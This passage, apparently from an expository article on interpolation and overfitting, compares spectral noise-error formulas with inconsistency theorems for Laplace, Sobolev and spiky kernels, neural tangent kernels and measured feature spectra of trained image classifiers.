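Suppose $s_j^2$ is 1.99 or 0.01 with equal probability. The factor is then about 50, and the noise error rises from $0.033\sigma^2$ to about $1.7\sigma^2$, while the effective-rank estimate stays at $0.035\sigma^2$. These inputs are still sub-Gaussian because $s_j$ is bounded. If the smaller value of $s_j^2$ shrinks fast enough as the sample grows, the noise error does not vanish, even for a benign covariance.

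The squared lengths reveal the problem. Their relative variance is 0.04 in the Gaussian example and about 1.07 after the multiplication.

### Kernels in a fixed dimension

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. Under mild conditions one can write it as

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i\lambda_i\,e_i(x)\,e_i(x') ,$$

where the functions $e_i$ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. Kernel regression is then linear regression on the features $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,e_i(x)$. As Mallinar and colleagues point out, the kernel's eigenvalues take the place of the covariance eigenvalues.

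These features are uncorrelated but far from independent. If $x$ is an angle $t$ on a circle and the kernel depends only on the difference between angles, the features are multiples of $\cos jt$ and $\sin jt$. The first pair determines $t$ and therefore all the others. The problem here is that some inputs are nearly parallel in feature space, even though all have the same length. Among 200 random points on a circle, the closest two are typically about 1/40,000 of the circumference apart, and most kernels give them almost identical features. Independent Gaussian vectors with a high effective rank are almost never that close.

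The best-known negative result concerns the Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with distance. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that its minimum-norm interpolator is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension $d$, meaning that the excess risk does not go to zero as the sample grows. This holds for every bandwidth (the distance over which the kernel falls off), even one chosen after looking at the data.

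- If the bandwidth is at least comparable to the typical distance between neighbouring samples, $n^{-1/d}$, the interpolator is smooth on that scale. Having fitted the noise at a sample, it stays wrong throughout a surrounding region with volume of order $1/n$. The errors around $n$ samples add up to a constant.
- If the bandwidth is much smaller, the interpolator consists of narrow bumps and is close to zero between the samples, so it misses the signal.

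This is the same conflict that arose for flat spectra.

*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extended the result to kernels of smoothness $s$, roughly the number of derivatives whose size the norm penalises. The proof covers $d/2 < s < 3d/4$, which includes the Laplace kernel in every dimension above 2. Buchholz conjectured that smoother kernels are inconsistent too, but the method fails for $s \ge d$, where the closest pairs of samples dominate the norm of the interpolator.

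Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, proved inconsistency in expectation for every $s > d/2$, for kernels on a sphere that depend only on the angle between inputs. For the range of $s$ that Buchholz treated, they also showed that a predictor is inconsistent even without an exact fit, if its training error is below $\sigma^2$ by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant times that of the interpolator. Stopping gradient descent slightly before an exact fit therefore doesn't make the predictor consistent. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* proves a similar lower bound for a wider family of norms, including some that don't come from kernels.

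### What the kernels' eigenvalues would predict

Working out the eigenvalues lets us compare these theorems with the Gaussian theory. The Laplace kernel gives a wave of frequency $p$ a weight that falls as $\lVert p\rVert^{-(d+1)}$, and the number of frequencies with norm below $P$ grows as $P^d$, so the $i$th eigenvalue falls as $i^{-(1+1/d)}$. For this power law, the ratio $k/r_k$ that Zhou and colleagues use to classify spectra tends to $1/d$. The Gaussian formula would then give a noise error of $\sigma^2/d$, which is a third of the noise variance in three dimensions and a hundredth in a hundred dimensions.

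| Kernel, fixed $d$ | Eigenvalues | Noise error by the Gaussian formula | What theorems establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | $i^{-(1+1/d)}$ | $\sigma^2/d$ | inconsistent for odd $d$ (Rakhlin and Zhai) and for $d > 2$ (Buchholz) |
| Smoothness $s$ | $i^{-2s/d}$ | $(2s/d-1)\,\sigma^2$ | inconsistent for $d/2 < s < 3d/4$ (Buchholz) and for all $s > d/2$ on the sphere (Haas and colleagues) |
| Smooth kernel plus a narrow spike | power law plus a floor | tends to 0 | consistent (Haas and colleagues) |

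The theorems and the formula agree on which kernels are harmful, even though the features are not independent. The sizes in the third column are extrapolations. The theorems only guarantee some positive constant, and Haas and colleagues note that their proof does not easily show how that constant depends on $d$.

In a 2022 experiment, Mallinar and colleagues fitted pure noise at random points on a sphere. The Laplace kernel's error was tempered and the much smoother Gaussian kernel's error was catastrophic, as expected from their spectra.

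A very slow form of benign overfitting may still be possible. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) describes a theorem showing that, for a broad class of kernels, the error cannot fall faster than $n^{-\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$. This does not rule out the rate $1/\ln n$, which independent features achieve in the boundary case $\lambda_i = i^{-1}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$.

### A kernel with a spike

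The last row of the table is a construction by Haas and colleagues. They add a very narrow kernel of height $\rho$ to an ordinary smooth kernel:

$$K(x,x') = K_{\text{smooth}}(x,x')+\rho\,K_{\text{spike}}(x,x') .$$

The spike is so narrow that its value for any pair of different training inputs is almost zero. Its Gram matrix is therefore close to $\rho I$, and adding the spike to the smooth kernel has the same effect on the fit as a ridge penalty. The interpolator nearly equals ridge regression with the smooth kernel, except very close to each training input, where a narrow spike carries it to the noisy response. With a suitable spike height and width, the interpolator achieves the best possible rate for a class of smooth target functions, up to a factor of $\ln^2 n$.

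A spike of width $\gamma$ adds a long, flat tail to the spectrum by spreading its total variance $\rho$ almost evenly over about $\gamma^{-d}$ directions. Haas and colleagues take $\gamma$ slightly smaller than $n^{-2/d}$, which is about the distance between the closest two samples. The tail then has more than $n^2$ directions, and $n/R_k$ is below about $1/n$. The spectrum is a decaying sequence plus a nearly constant term, like the finite-dimensional example of Bartlett and colleagues. The input dimension can stay fixed because the number of directions in feature space still grows.

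### Kernels in high dimensions

Common kernels develop a flat tail without a spike when the input dimension grows with the sample size. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the kernel depends only on the angle between them. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. For inputs with 100 coordinates, there are 100 linear eigenfunctions, 5,049 quadratic ones and more than 170,000 cubic ones. If there are 1,000 samples and each degree has a similar total variance, the constant and linear functions form the head and the rest form the tail. The Gaussian estimate of the noise error is then at most $0.10+0.20 = 0.30$ times the noise variance.

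Rotationally invariant kernels largely lose the signal in the tail of the spectrum. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, prove that these kernels are inconsistent in high dimensions unless the true function is a low-degree polynomial.

### What the linear approximation says about networks

A very wide network whose weights $w$ move little from their random starting point $w_0$ is almost linear in those weights:

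$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_wf(x;w_0)^\top(w-w_0) .$$

The gradient $\nabla_wf(x;w_0)$ is the feature vector, and the inner product of two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. Gradient descent then finds the smallest change of weights that fits the data. If the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues applied, the tail effective ranks of these gradients would determine how much harm the memorised noise does.

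Bartlett and colleagues pointed out that their result does not apply to such wide networks, because the gradients are not a linear transformation of independent components. They also called the setting somewhat unrealistic, and the approximation leaves out any change in the features during training.

In a fixed dimension, the linear approximation would even predict that interpolating noisy data is harmful. Haas and colleagues prove that overfitting with the tangent kernel of fully connected ReLU networks is inconsistent for any fixed depth. ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. On a $d$-dimensional sphere, the eigenvalues of this kernel fall as $i^{-(1+1/d)}$, like those of the Laplace kernel.

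They then translated the spike into an activation function. In a 2023 experiment, they trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. With ReLU, the network fitted the noise and predicted poorly. When they added a small oscillation to the activation, $0.014\sin(100x+\pi/4)$, the network still fitted every point but came close to the best possible test error. They say it is unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks and datasets.

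A calculation by Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, helps to explain why the ripple works. They study features $f(w^\top x)$ with random weights $w$, and expand the activation $f$ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. By a heuristic argument, the high-degree terms add nearly a multiple of the identity to the feature covariance, which gives the spectrum a flat floor. For a step function, terms of degree three and above supply 18 per cent of the mean squared output, and with 10,000 features the middle of the measured spectrum lies within 1 per cent of the predicted floor. For ReLU, these terms supply only 2.3 per cent, and the rest of the spectrum hides the floor. The ripple of Haas and colleagues also puts weight on high-degree terms, so it adds the kind of tail that absorbs noise.

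### A test on features of real images

*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* tests how well the spectral formula predicts the harm from fitted noise. It uses 1,797 64-pixel images of handwritten digits and computes 3,000 random ReLU features from each. These images are the whole population, so the covariance is known exactly. Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli fitted pure noise to 300 randomly chosen images and repeated this 60 times. They also rescaled the features along selected eigenvectors to see whether the formula predicted the effect. The table gives the noise share, the fraction of the total squared error that comes from fitting noise when there is no signal.

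| Change to the features | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.560 |
| Top 5 variances multiplied by 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.562 |
| Top 20 variances multiplied by 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.775 |
| Top 60 variances lowered to the level of the next | 0.509 | 0.483 |
| 300 low variances multiplied by 10 | 0.465 | 0.470 |
| 300 low variances multiplied by 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.727 |

Fitting noise is far from harmless here, since a share of 0.56 means it adds about $1.3\sigma^2$ to the error. The formula slightly underestimates the error for the original features, but it correctly predicts the effect of changing 300 weak directions.

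The formula fails when the top 20 variances increase a thousandfold. It predicts that the interpolator already fits those directions almost completely, so nothing should change. In the simulation, the added error rises to about $3.4\sigma^2$, three times the predicted $1.1\sigma^2$. Two ways of computing the solution agreed to ten digits, so a numerical fault is unlikely. The paper attributes the jump to dependence between the strong and weak directions. Gaussian features with the same covariance would have a share near 0.53, so no theory based on the covariance alone can be right for both.

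### Features that a network has learned

The paper's experiment with a single large gradient step shows that the formula can also fail once a network has begun to learn. The gradient step was nearly rank one, with a second singular value only 2 per cent of the first. But the activation function spread the change across more directions, and the number of eigenvalues above a given level changed by up to 299, depending on the level.

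At the largest step size, fitting noise added about $1.9\sigma^2$ to the error instead of the predicted $1.0\sigma^2$. So a strong learned direction can be harmful even when the spectrum implies it is harmless, if the features become far from Gaussian.

Paquette and colleagues computed the covariance of every layer's features in fully trained image classifiers, using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They fitted a power law $i^{-\alpha}$ to eigenvalues 11 to 200, leaving out the first ten because in trained networks these mainly reflect the average features of the ten classes. For the raw images, $\alpha$ was 1.35.

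| Trained network | Test accuracy | $\alpha$, flattest layer | $\alpha$, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | 58% | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Convolutional | 87% | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 84% | 0.33 | 1.40 |

Training flattened the spectra of the intermediate layers but made the last layer's spectrum steeper than that of the images. If the power laws continued indefinitely and the Gaussian formula applied, fitting noise with last-layer features would add between $0.40\sigma^2$ and $0.53\sigma^2$ to the test error, which would be tempered overfitting.

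These figures are only an extrapolation, since Paquette and colleagues measured spectra and did not fit noise. They warn that the exponent depends on the range of eigenvalues used to estimate it. No layer had more than 16,384 features, so a linear model on one layer could not fit arbitrary noise in all 50,000 images. It could with smaller samples, but the relevant eigenvalues might then lie outside the range used to estimate the exponent.

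The theorem also assumes that the features do not depend on the label noise, but a trained network learns its features from the same noisy labels that its last layer fits. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting fresh samples after the gradient step. Their experiment tests whether learned features can absorb new noise, but not what happened to the noise in the original training data.

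### Effective rank as a sign of collapse

Deep-learning researchers also use effective rank to detect representation collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs into a few directions. For this they usually compute the participation ratio or the entropy version from all the eigenvalues of a layer's activity. A low value can show that the layer distinguishes fewer inputs than its width would allow, but not whether fitting noise would do harm.

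The two problems from the start illustrate the difference. The harmless one has a participation ratio of 45 and the harmful one has a ratio of 400, so the harmful one looks much less collapsed. In the harmless problem, five strong directions keep the ratio low despite a tail of rank 20,000. A classifier that separates its classes well can also have a low participation ratio because the differences between class averages dominate the variance.
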